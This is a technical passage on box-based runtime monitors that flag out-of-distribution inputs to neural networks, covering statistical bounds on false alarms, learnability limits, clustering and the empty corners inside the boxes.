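The fitted box is the range of the training sample, so it depends on which images are in the dataset. The outer box is the smallest box that encloses the feature support. The fitted box always lies inside the outer box and grows towards it as data accumulate. If a feature has a normal distribution, the outer box is unbounded in that dimension and the fitted range keeps growing. The largest of 1,000 normal values is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100,000 is about 4.4.

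Finally, "in-distribution" may refer to the conditions the system was designed for, called its operational design domain. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the borders of a box as a proxy for the boundary of this domain, because the monitor accepts anything inside the box. But the designers decide what the domain includes. If they promise that the system works in snow but the training images all show summer roads, the box reflects only the summer roads.

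Three difficult images show how much the meanings of "in-distribution support" differ. The first is a valid but rare picture of a stop sign half covered in snow, with no similar picture in the training set. The second is a badly blurred picture of a stop sign. The third shows a kind of sign introduced after training, for which the network computes the same features as for a training image of a stop sign.

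| Meaning of "in-distribution" | Snowy stop sign | Blurred stop sign | New sign with a stop sign's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support of the inputs | in | in only if such blur can occur in the training distribution | out |
| High-density region | out | out | out |
| Support of the features | in | in if the features hardly react to blur | in |
| Range of the training sample | depends on its features | depends on its features | in |
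| Operational design domain | in if it includes snow | in if it includes an unfocused lens | in if it includes the roads where the sign stands |

A warning about the snowy sign is an error if "in-distribution" means the support, but correct if it means a high-density region. The new sign may lie within the operational design domain, although the network has no class for it and the box cannot flag it.

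Researchers' definitions differ in the same way. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) define OOD data as data from classes the network did not see in training. By that definition, the new sign is OOD but the blurred one is not. Yahiaoui and colleagues say that OOD inputs may also come from noise or a shift in the distribution, so the blurred sign could count as OOD. In the statistical results below, a false alarm is a warning on an input from the same distribution as the data used to fit the box.

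### What "converged" assumes

Henzinger and colleagues claim that false alarms disappear once a box has "converged", meaning that training the monitor on any new input of a known class would no longer enlarge the box. They state in their second proposition that a monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class. They conclude that all warnings from such a monitor are genuine.

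To prove this, suppose the network predicts "stop sign" for an image that does show a stop sign. Because the box for stop signs has converged, adding this image would not enlarge it. A point that doesn't enlarge the box already lies inside it, so the monitor accepts the image. So if the monitor rejects a prediction of "stop sign", the image does not show one.

The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of convergence. A box has converged when no correctly classified input of a known class would enlarge it, which means that the monitor accepts all such inputs. The proposition is true, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular box has converged.

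It also guarantees less than "genuine" suggests. A box that covers the whole feature space counts as converged, but its monitor never issues a warning. A genuine warning means only that the predicted class is wrong. For example, if the network mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign, a warning is genuine even though yield signs are a known class.

Exact convergence is rare for continuous features. If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1, the range of *n* independent values leaves out 2/(*n* + 1) of the probability on average, which never reaches zero. If the feature is normal, no finite range can converge. A common exception is a lower limit of zero on a post-activation ReLU feature, since no later value can be negative.

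An engineer also can't establish convergence by waiting for the box to stop growing. If *m* new independent images all fall inside a box, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of the next one falling outside is below about 3/*m*, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 images. This bound applies only to the distribution the images came from. It doesn't extend to "any new input of a known class", which might include a stop sign photographed through fog if the dataset has no fog.

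Henzinger and colleagues simulate convergence by enlarging the boxes to cover the known-class test images, then running the monitor on the same test set. This eliminates false alarms by construction, since a monitor never flags an image used to fit it. On their benchmarks, the larger boxes still often detect almost as many novel inputs as before.

The traffic sign dataset has fewer than 1,000 training images per class. Henzinger and colleagues judged this too few for the boxes to converge sufficiently, so they used fewer, coarser groups of training points and enlarged every box by 10 percent.

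### A bound on false alarms

Even without convergence, we can bound how often a box raises false alarms if the new input is exchangeable with the *n* inputs used to fit the box. Exchangeable means that reordering all *n* + 1 inputs would not change their joint distribution, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. We must also fix the feature map φ before drawing the inputs.

For a single feature, the new input exceeds the recorded maximum only if its value is strictly the largest of all *n* + 1 values. At most one input can have the strictly largest value, and by symmetry each is equally likely to have it, so the probability is at most 1/(*n* + 1). The same bound applies to the probability that the new value is strictly the smallest. The new value therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability at most 2/(*n* + 1).

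A box with *d* features gives the new input *d* ranges to violate. The chance of violating at least one is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(false alarm) ≤ 2*d*/(*n* + 1).

The bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or how the features depend on one another.

We can also see this by counting faces. A box over *d* features has 2*d* faces, one for each feature's minimum and one for its maximum. If we fit a box to all *n* + 1 inputs and then refit it without one of them, that input falls outside the new box only if it alone set a face of the original. At most 2*d* inputs can each set a face alone, and the new input is as likely as any other to be one of them.

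The four training inputs from the previous section have the pre-activation features (1, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1). If we remove (3, 1), the largest first feature among the others is 2, so (3, 1) falls outside their box. The points (2, 2) and (1, −1) also each fall outside when removed on their own, but (1, 1) stays inside. So each of three points is the only point on some face of the full box, while the bound allows four such points.

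CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. With that many exchangeable images, the bound for a box on the 512 features of ResNet-18's penultimate layer is 1,024/5,001, or about 20 percent. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, which gives a bound of 1,024/501. This is more than 1, so it is uninformative. A bound of 1 percent requires about 102,400 images.

### How pessimistic the bound is

The bound is nearly tight if the features are continuous and independent. The chance that a box built from *n* images and *d* features raises a false alarm on an ordinary input is then exactly 1 − (1 − 2/(*n* + 1))ᵈ. With 512 features, this is 18.5 percent for 5,000 images and 87 percent for 500.

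Features in a real network are usually far from independent. An unusual image tends to be extreme in many features at once, so it may set dozens of faces, and the bound counts it once for each. If all 512 features always moved together, the false-alarm rate for a box fitted to 5,000 images would be at most 0.04 percent. With ReLU, if most neurons are off for several fitting images, their lower limits are zero and the bound also falls by nearly half.

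An engineer can estimate the false-alarm rate by counting the fitting images that would each fall outside a box built from all the others. This requires storing only the two lowest and two highest values of each feature. If 150 of 5,000 exchangeable images would fall outside, the estimated rate is 3 percent, well below the bound of 20 percent.

The bound holds on average over random draws of the fitting set, so one unlucky set could give a box with a much higher false-alarm rate. Statisticians, learning theorists and control engineers have each studied how far a particular box's rate can be from the average.

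### Tolerance limits, rectangles and scenarios

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked on the one-feature case in 1941. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes his equation, which gives the sample size needed for the sample's extremes to enclose a desired share of any continuous population with a specified probability. For independent values, the probability that the range encloses at least a share *p* is

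1 − *n*pⁿ⁻¹ + (*n* − 1)pⁿ.

The range of 93 values has a 95 percent chance of enclosing at least 95 percent of the population. The formula is the same for every continuous distribution.

Doctors face this problem with many features when they compare a patient's blood tests with the ranges found in healthy people. If 20 independent tests each have a range that covers 95 percent of healthy people, about 64 percent of healthy people fall outside at least one range. Lucagbo and Mathew (2024) therefore treat the ranges jointly, as a box, in *Nonparametric Rectangular Prediction Regions for Setting Reference Regions in Laboratory Medicine*.

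In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), the learning theorists Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of learning what "medium build" means from the heights and weights of men, each labelled as having a medium build or not. They assume that the true concept is a rectangle, such as 150 to 185 pounds and 5'4" to 6'0". The learner records the lowest and highest weights and heights among the men labelled medium, just as a box monitor records the lowest and highest values it observes.

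Their proof places a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each side of the true rectangle. If the sample includes a man in each of the four strips, the learnt rectangle reaches into all of them, and the part of the true rectangle it misses has probability at most ε. The chance that *n* men all fall outside a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one strip is empty is at most four times this. In *d* dimensions, the learner needs at most (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ) examples to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ.

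For 512 features, an error of 20 percent and 95 percent confidence, this formula requires about 51,000 examples. The average error is already near 20 percent with 5,000. Most of the difference comes from treating the strips separately. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988) studied prediction from random examples directly, including the case of rectangles, in *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*.

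The scenario approach, a method from optimisation and control, gives a much sharper answer. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, explain that it finds the best solution that works for a finite number of sampled outcomes, without knowing their distribution. Fitting a box is a problem of this kind, because we choose the 2*d* lower and upper limits to minimise the sum of the side lengths while keeping every sampled input inside.

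In this setting, the false-alarm rate is the "violation probability", the chance that a new sample breaks the constraints. An image that alone sets a face of the box is a "support constraint", which *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines as a sample whose removal improves the solution. The number of support constraints cannot exceed the number of values to be chosen, so a box has at most 2*d*.

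The approach's main theorem bounds the chance that the violation probability exceeds ε. For a box over *d* features, the bound is the chance of getting fewer than 2*d* heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With one feature, this reproduces Wilks's formula. With 512 features and 5,000 independent images, the false-alarm rate is below about 21.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. Bringing that bound below 20 percent takes about 5,400 images rather than 51,000. An unlucky fitting set is therefore a minor worry at this size.

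According to *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019), the theorem is exact when the number of support constraints always equals its maximum, and conservative otherwise. A box reaches its maximum of 2*d* when a different image sets each of its faces. Correlated features keep the number lower, so the simple bound is often conservative too.

### Why the network's training images don't qualify

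All these guarantees require φ to be fixed independently of the fitting images. Henzinger and colleagues typically fit the monitor to the same images that trained the network, although they note that this is not required. Training adjusts φ to those images, so replacing one with a new image and retraining would change φ, which breaks the symmetry between old and new inputs.

In an extreme case, a network could memorise its training set so thoroughly that one feature equals 1 on every training image and some other number on every other image. The monitor would record the range [1, 1] for that feature and flag every new input, however many training images there were.

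Real networks are less extreme, but they still treat training images differently from new ones. The CIFAR-10 networks in Henzinger and colleagues' experiments classified 99 percent of their training images correctly and between 71 and 95 percent of their test images, depending on how many classes they had learnt. This gap shows that a network's outputs on training images are a poor guide to its outputs on new ones, although it doesn't measure how much the feature ranges differ.

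An engineer can use the bound by fitting the box to images held out from training, provided that nobody used those images to choose the network or the monitored features. If the monitor fits the box only to correctly classified images, as Henzinger and colleagues' does, the bound applies to new inputs that the network classifies correctly.

An option that needs fewer images is to fit the box to the training images and use the held-out ones only to measure false alarms. The box is then fixed before the test, so the number of features doesn't affect how many held-out images are needed. If none of 299 independent held-out images triggers a warning, the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using the bound, the engineer would need over 100,000 images to guarantee that rate even on average. To make the same 95 percent confidence statement about each class, the engineer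 needs 299 held-out images of each.

Held-out images help only if they resemble future inputs. Five thousand consecutive frames from one drive are nearly copies of one another, so they contain much less information than 5,000 independent photographs. None of these bounds applies if the monitor is used in another country or with another camera.

### Why misses have no such bound

The false-alarm bound holds because an ordinary new input is interchangeable with the inputs used to fit the box. OOD inputs have no such connection to those inputs. Any monitor that accepts at least one input could miss every OOD input, because they might all be copies of one it accepts. Limiting misses therefore requires an assumption about what OOD inputs are like.

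Fang and colleagues studied which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable, in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2022. Their learner sees only in-distribution data and must choose a detector from a given collection. They call OOD detection learnable if, as the data grow, the learner's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the collection, at a common rate for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions considered.

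*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extended version) proves that OOD detection is not learnable if every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions is possible. The only exceptions are trivial collections of detectors that all accept the same inputs. The main obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same images can come from both, a training set of in-distribution images can't be used to determine how often that happens.

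Fang and colleagues prove that, for many collections of detectors, assuming the two supports are disjoint is still not enough. Their theorem applies when the collection has a finite VC dimension, each input is flagged by at least one detector, and there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Blumer and colleagues show that it is 2*d* for boxes. Box monitors meet all three conditions when the feature map is fixed and continuous and the input space is continuous.

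Suppose a monitor uses one feature, and half of the in-distribution inputs have values spread between 0 and 1 and the other half between 2 and 3. Suppose also that 60 percent of the inputs the monitor receives in use are OOD.

- If the OOD values lie between 4 and 5, the interval [0, 3] makes no errors. The interval [0, 1] wrongly flags half of the ordinary inputs, an error of 20 percent.
- If the OOD values lie between 1.2 and 1.8, [0, 3] accepts all of them, an error of 60 percent. The interval [0, 1] is now the best choice, and its error is still 20 percent.

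The training data are the same in both situations, so adding more would not help the learner choose between the intervals. Two intervals would solve this example, but the theorem also covers detectors with any fixed number of boxes. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so replacing the accept-or-flag decision with a score does not avoid the problem.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learnable with disjoint supports when there are finitely many possible inputs and one known class, but only if the collection of candidate rules contains almost every possible rule for accepting and flagging inputs. Boxes can express far too few rules to meet this condition. They conclude that we should not expect one OOD detector to work everywhere.

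### Which assumptions help

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study learnability when the learner can use a detector of any shape. They distinguish uniform learning, where one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions, from non-uniform learning, where the learner may need more data for some pairs than for others and decides when to stop.

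Disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learning. Suppose ordinary inputs fall on many isolated points and all OOD inputs fall on one other point. A point missing from the learner's sample might then be a rare ordinary input or the OOD one. Flagging all unseen points may cause many false alarms, and accepting them may miss every OOD input. The learner can't tell from its sample whether the sample is large enough.

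This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some detector in the collection makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if a share α of the inputs is OOD, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs with disjoint supports. This bound is 25 percent when half the inputs are OOD.

Stronger assumptions do make learning possible. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for inputs with at least two coordinates.

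| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | yes | yes, if the in-distribution support has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities varies smoothly at a known rate | yes | yes, if the in-distribution support has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex in-distribution support | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
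| Disjoint supports, and a convex in-distribution support with a density | yes | not guaranteed, even with a known maximum size |

For supports more than τ apart, the learner is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts everything within τ of a training input. It can't miss an OOD input, because none is that close, and its false alarms become rarer as the training inputs fill the support. For convex supports, the learner accepts the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull lies inside the support, so this learner can't miss an OOD input either. The distribution needs a density because otherwise nearly all the probability could lie on the edge of the support. If most inputs fall exactly on a circle, for example, the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points and leaves out the rest of it.

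Neither guarantee carries over to boxes. Suppose two features are uniformly distributed inside a circle of radius 1. With more data, the fitted box grows towards the square around the circle, and about 21 percent of that square lies outside the circle. The in-distribution support is convex, and OOD inputs near a corner of the square are about 0.4 away from it, so the two supports are separate. A box fitted to enough data still accepts nearly all of these inputs, rejecting only those extremely close to the square's edge.

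A box monitor needs an assumption that matches its shape, namely that every OOD input has at least one feature outside the outer box, the smallest box that encloses the feature support. Under this assumption, the monitor has no misses because the fitted box lies inside the outer box, and the false-alarm bound still holds. Blumer and colleagues similarly assume that "medium build" is a rectangle. Their learner never wrongly includes anyone because the learnt rectangle lies inside the true one.

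For road signs, this means that every unfamiliar sign would have to have at least one feature value outside the range that familiar signs could produce. In-distribution data cannot confirm this because they contain no unfamiliar signs. The new sign with a stop sign's features violates the assumption, and the monitor will keep accepting it no matter how many more stop signs the engineers collect.

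## Fitting several boxes, and the empty space inside them

Because a box limits each feature separately, it includes combinations of values that no training input produced. Engineers can remove much of this empty space by dividing the training points into groups and fitting a smaller box to each.

### Why one box is mostly empty

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two classes and two monitored features. The network correctly classifies four training inputs of class 1, with features (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It misclassifies two training inputs of class 2 as class 1, with features (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381).

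A single box around the four correct points is [0.078, 0.79] × [0.062, 0.71]. Both misclassified inputs lie inside it, so the monitor accepts them. If the lower two points get one box and the upper two get another, the misclassified inputs fall in the gap between the boxes, and the monitor flags them. The two small boxes have about 5 percent of the area of the large one.

The single box is mostly empty because the points form two separate groups and because the two features rise together, which leaves the upper-left and lower-right corners bare. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that a union of boxes need not be convex, so it can leave out a point that lies between two groups, which a single box can't do.

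Splitting the data also helps when it forms one continuous group, if the features are correlated. If *d* features are always equal and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single box around the data is the whole unit cube. If we cut the data into *k* equal segments, each box has sides of length 1/*k*, and the total volume is *k* × (1/*k*)ᵈ = *k*¹⁻ᵈ. Ten boxes then fill a tenth of the square for two features and a billionth of the cube for ten. If the features were independent and uniform, the data would fill the cube, and splitting it would barely reduce the total volume.

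### From training images to cluster boxes

Henzinger and colleagues fit the boxes separately for each class, because the labels already provide a first grouping. For the class "stop sign", for example, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Run the training images of stop signs through the network, and keep the monitored layer's values for those that it classifies correctly.
2. Divide these lists of values into clusters of similar points.
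3. Record each feature's minimum and maximum within each cluster.

With *k* boxes for the predicted class and *d* features, checking a new input takes at most about *kd* comparisons.

Henzinger and colleagues say that leaving out misclassified images is not crucial, but doing so reduced misses in their experiments. The clustering step is also optional, but they found it can improve precision substantially. Clustering takes far longer than fitting the boxes. On CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues needed 46 seconds to run the network on the training images, 14 seconds to cluster the results and less than 0.1 seconds to compute the minima and maxima.

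### Choosing the number of clusters with τ

Henzinger and colleagues use k-means clustering. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The objective is to minimise the inertia, the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres.

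Clustering requires choosing the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. Henzinger and colleagues choose it by starting with one cluster and adding more until the relative improvement in inertia falls below a threshold τ. If *I*ₖ is the inertia with *k* clusters, the algorithm stops at *k* when 1 − *I*ₖ₊₁/*I*ₖ < τ.

For example, Wu and colleagues use five points: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The best possible clusterings have the following inertias.

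| Number of clusters | Inertia | Improvement from adding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.072 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.218 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.110 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | none possible |

With τ = 1, the algorithm keeps all five points in one box. With τ = 0.6, it stops at two clusters, one with the first three points and one with the last two. With τ = 0.4, it continues until every point has its own cluster, and each box shrinks to a single point that almost no new input will match. A smaller τ gives more and smaller boxes, but a small change in τ can change the number of clusters a lot because the improvement from adding clusters doesn't fall steadily.

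Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and τ = 0.3 for the traffic signs, which have fewer images per class. Wu and colleagues object that using a single τ for every class and layer is too crude, and that the earlier work did not examine how τ affects the monitor.

### Measuring how much space the boxes cover

Wu and colleagues introduce a measure called clustering coverage, which compares the cluster boxes with the single box around all the points. They divide each side of the single box into as many equal parts as there are points, which cuts the box into cells. Coverage is the share of these cells that the cluster boxes touch.

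The single box around the five points is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Dividing each side into five gives 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high.

- The box around the first three points is [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0]. It is narrow enough to fit in the first column, and it reaches from the second row to the fifth, so it touches 4 cells.
- The box around the last two points is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. It stays within the first row and reaches from the third column to the fifth, so it touches 3 cells.

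The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The two boxes fill only 12.5 percent of the single box's area. Coverage is higher because a cell counts in full even if a box touches only part of it.

With 5,000 points and 40 features there are about 10¹⁴⁸ cells, far too many to list. But a program can count the cells that one box touches by multiplying the number it touches along each feature. Adding up the counts for all the boxes gives an upper bound on coverage, because it counts overlaps more than once. Subtracting the overlap of every pair of boxes from this total gives a lower bound. For the output layer of an MNIST network, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1 percent.

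Wu and colleagues found that coverage hardly changes when τ is close to 0 or 1, so they search for the range in between, where τ makes a difference. To find the upper end of this range, they first try τ = 0.5. If coverage there is clearly lower than at τ = 1, the upper end must be higher, and they try 0.75. Otherwise they try 0.25. They keep halving the interval until it is short enough, then find the lower end in the same way.

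This search needs no OOD data, but coverage measures only volume. A box that spans half the range of each of 40 features has about a trillionth of the single box's volume. If most OOD inputs fall inside that smaller box, the monitor still misses them.

Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their monitors on images. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, the last four layers of an MNIST network and twelve values of τ from 1 to 0.01. They gave the monitors 10,000 MNIST images and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. At the output layer, monitors with smaller boxes generally missed fewer of the inputs they should have flagged. The number of correctly accepted digits mostly stayed the same until τ fell below 0.1, so the boxes at higher values were larger than necessary. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, however, changing τ made no difference.

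### Clustering by which neurons are on

K-means uses Euclidean distance, which becomes less useful for distinguishing points as the number of features grows. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid this problem by using one set of features to form the clusters and another to fit the boxes. In a fully connected ReLU network, they cluster the inputs by which neurons are on or off, comparing these patterns by Hamming distance, and then fit each box to the neurons' pre-activations.

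For convolutional networks, the clustering compares the fraction of positions at which each channel is active, using Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences). The boxes are then fitted to all the channel summaries and the penultimate layer.

Grouping similar patterns also makes the accepted region simpler. A box around similar patterns allows fewer combinations of neuron states, so the region has fewer convex pieces.

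Yahiaoui and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the chosen number remains. The distance between two clusters can be defined in several ways. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, while complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members. In a long row of evenly spaced points, single linkage can keep extending one cluster along the row because the next point is always near. Complete linkage tends to produce short clusters because a point added to one end of a long cluster is far from the other end. Short clusters suit boxes better because a long, tilted cluster leaves much of its box empty.

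More than *h* neurons can change state within a cluster even if no two of its patterns differ in more than *h* neurons. For example, any two of the patterns 100, 010 and 001 differ in two positions, but all three neurons change state across the cluster. Compact clusters therefore limit the number of pieces less tightly than the largest Hamming distance suggests.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested these choices on OpenOOD, scoring each input by how many intervals it violates. They clustered on the channels' minima, maxima or active fractions, or on the penultimate layer, but the choice made little difference, changing the AUROC by at most 1.4 percentage points on any test. The active fraction did best on three of the four tests, with 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, 90.7 percent on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and 88.0 percent on CIFAR-100 far-OOD. It did worst on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, with 77.5 percent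 against 78.8 percent for the penultimate layer.

The choice of linkage mattered more when there were many clusters. With single linkage, adding clusters barely changed the AUROC, probably because its long clusters still had large boxes. With complete linkage, adding clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 for both near-OOD and far-OOD data, but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-100 for near-OOD data. Average linkage usually fell between the two, and k-means did worse than complete linkage.

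### What small clusters cost

By default, Yahiaoui and colleagues' method sets the number of clusters for each class to the square root of its number of training images, rounded down. This gives 70 clusters per class for CIFAR-10, with an average of about 71 images each, and 22 for CIFAR-100, with about 23 each.

A box fitted to so few images has noisy edges, because each edge depends on one extreme value. If the *n* images are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a single feature's range leaves out 2/(*n* + 1) of that distribution on average. This is 0.04 percent for 5,000 images, 2.8 percent for 71 and 8.3 percent for 23. With hundreds of features, an ordinary new image is likely to fall outside at least one range, although a neighbouring box may still accept it. Yahiaoui and colleagues say that noisy extremes are probably why more clusters worsen results on CIFAR-100 near-OOD.

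One solution is to fit many small boxes and then enlarge them. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image. It sets the number of clusters for each class by dividing the number of training points in the class by ρ, the target number of points per cluster. Some classes end up with thousands of boxes. *BAM* then enlarges the boxes until the monitor accepts 95 percent of in-distribution detections.

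Performance changed little as ρ varied from 100 to 300. The enlargement may explain some of this stability, since it moves the edges outward whenever they are too tight. The thousands of boxes did not slow the detector much. The monitor for the "car" class of one driving dataset had 7,000 boxes with 1,024 features each, or about 14 million stored limits. Processing an image with 1,000 candidate objects took 94.4 milliseconds with the monitor and 85.4 without it.

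### Corners that contain no data

Even a compact cluster can leave most of its box empty. If the points fill a ball, the tightest box around them is a cube. The ball fills 79 percent of the square in two dimensions, but only 0.25 percent of the cube in ten. The empty space lies towards the corners.

In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng and colleagues define a corner as a small region where every feature is within a distance δ of its lower or upper limit. A corner is supported if at least one training input has features in it, and unsupported otherwise. The monitor accepts inputs whose features fall in an unsupported corner, although there is no training data on how the network behaves there.

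A box with *d* features has 2ᵈ corners, because each feature can be near its lower or upper limit. With 40 features, that is about 1.1 trillion corners. If δ is small enough that the corners don't overlap, each training image can support at most one of them. The 60,000 training images of MNIST therefore support at most one corner in 18 million.

These numbers don't measure how often the monitor will miss an OOD input. Many corners may be impossible to reach, for example because two neurons respond to opposite patterns and no image drives both to their maximum. But we can't tell from the training data which corners are impossible to reach and which are rare.

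### Finding the corners farthest from the data

A trillion corners are too many to test, so Cheng and colleagues look for those farthest from the training data. They first turn each training point into a string of bits. With three bits per feature, a value near the lower limit becomes 000 and one near the upper limit becomes 111. They split the range between these into two equal intervals, coding the lower one as 001 and the upper one as 011. Moving to the next interval changes exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of steps between the points.

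One of their examples uses the box [0, 1] × [2, 3] with five training points and δ = 0.15. Two of its corners are unsupported, the bottom left (000000) and the top right (111111). The table shows how far each training point is from these two corners.

| Training point | Code | Distance from bottom left | Distance from top right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2.9) | 000111 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.3, 2.6) | 001011 | 3 | 3 |
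| (0.6, 2.3) | 011001 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.8, 2.8) | 011011 | 4 | 2 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | 111000 | 3 | 3 |

If we require corners to be more than two steps from every training point, we keep the bottom left corner and drop the top right one, because the training point (0.8, 2.8) is close to it.

For 40 features, Cheng and colleagues perform the same search with binary decision diagrams, the compact graphs that Boolean monitors use to store sets of patterns. One diagram stores the strings of all the training points. Another stores all the corners without listing them, by encoding the rule that each feature's bits are all 0 or all 1. Subtracting the first set from the second leaves the unsupported corners.

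To remove corners close to the data, the program enlarges the set of training strings. For each bit position, it adds copies of the strings with that bit flipped. One pass through all the positions adds every string that differs from a training string in one bit, and each further pass extends the distance by one bit. The program then subtracts the enlarged set from the unsupported corners. If the monitor has several boxes, it also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

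### Lowering the network's confidence in empty corners

Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in the penultimate layer of an MNIST network and 84 in a traffic-sign network. For each network, they sampled 10 points from each of 1,000 unsupported corners and fed them directly into the part of the network after the monitored layer. The MNIST network gave high softmax probabilities to samples from many corners more than three steps from the training data. An input that reached one of these corners would therefore pass the box monitor and could also pass a confidence check.

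The network is repaired by retraining only the layers after the monitored one. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the features don't change and the existing boxes remain valid. The retraining data consist of the features of the original training images, with their usual labels, and the corner samples, labelled with equal probability for every class (1/10 for each digit in MNIST).

After retraining, the network gave all the corner samples a top probability of about 1/10. Accuracy on the training images fell from 99.34 to 99.24 percent. Accuracy on the test images rose from 98.80 to 98.84 percent, or about four more correct images out of 10,000.

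The repair barely reduced accuracy, but it covered only 1,000 of about a trillion corners. The reported improvement doesn't show how well the lower confidence generalizes to the other corners. The box monitor still accepts inputs in the repaired corners, so a system must also check the softmax probability to benefit from the repair.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to produce images whose features land in chosen corners. They first used heat maps to find which parts of an image drive each neuron to its highest or lowest value, so that they could combine those parts into new images. This failed for a 20 km/h speed sign because the areas behind the highest and lowest values overlapped too much. They then used gradient descent to alter existing images until their features reached a corner. This worked in some cases, including a handwritten 1 that the network then read as a 4. It was harder when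 δ was small, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists.

### Balls, octagons and rotated boxes

Other shapes can cut off empty corners, but they have drawbacks. A ball, for example, has the same radius in every direction. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, a ball that includes both ranges also accepts values of the first neuron as high as about 50. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, also found Euclidean distance unsuitable for networks whose neurons have different scales.

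An octagon adds limits on pairs of features to those of a box, so it can cut off a corner if the two features never reach that corner's extremes together. For *d* features, an octagon needs 2*d*² limits, while a box needs 2*d*. With 40 features, that is 3,200 limits instead of 80, and with 512 features, 524,288 instead of 1,024. Tighter limits can also cause more false alarms.

Octagons don't remove all empty corners either. For example, if the training points are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), every pair of features takes all four combinations of 0 and 1, so the octagon's extra limits on pairs of features exclude nothing from the cube. The corner (1, 1, 1) is inside the octagon, although no training point is there.

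Lukina and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to rotate the features before clustering. PCA finds uncorrelated axes along which the data vary most. If two features always rise together, a box aligned with these axes can be a thin strip along the diagonal instead of a large square. In their experiments, this step tended to separate the classes further and made the monitor more precise. Rotation adds a matrix multiplication for each input, and limits on the rotated axes are harder to interpret because each applies to a mixture of neurons. A single rotation also can't fit a box tightly to a curved cluster or separate two distant groups, so Lukina and colleagues still use k-means to cluster the rotated features.

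### Boxes learned by gradient descent

All the boxes so far come from minima and maxima, after a separate clustering step. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) instead learn the positions and sizes of the boxes by gradient descent. Their method, DIFFINT, works on tables of numbers, such as medical measurements, and its boxes bound the original columns rather than a classifier's internal features.

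For every feature, each box has a centre *m* and a half-width ln(1 + *e*^δ), where *m* and δ are learned. (This δ is unrelated to the width of a corner.) The half-width is positive for any δ. Gradient descent can't adjust a hard edge, because moving the edge slightly usually doesn't change which points are inside. Diop and Plantevit therefore use soft edges, where membership falls gradually from nearly 1 well inside the interval to nearly 0 well outside. With their settings and features that range from −1 to 1, membership is at most 0.12 at a distance of 0.2 beyond an edge.

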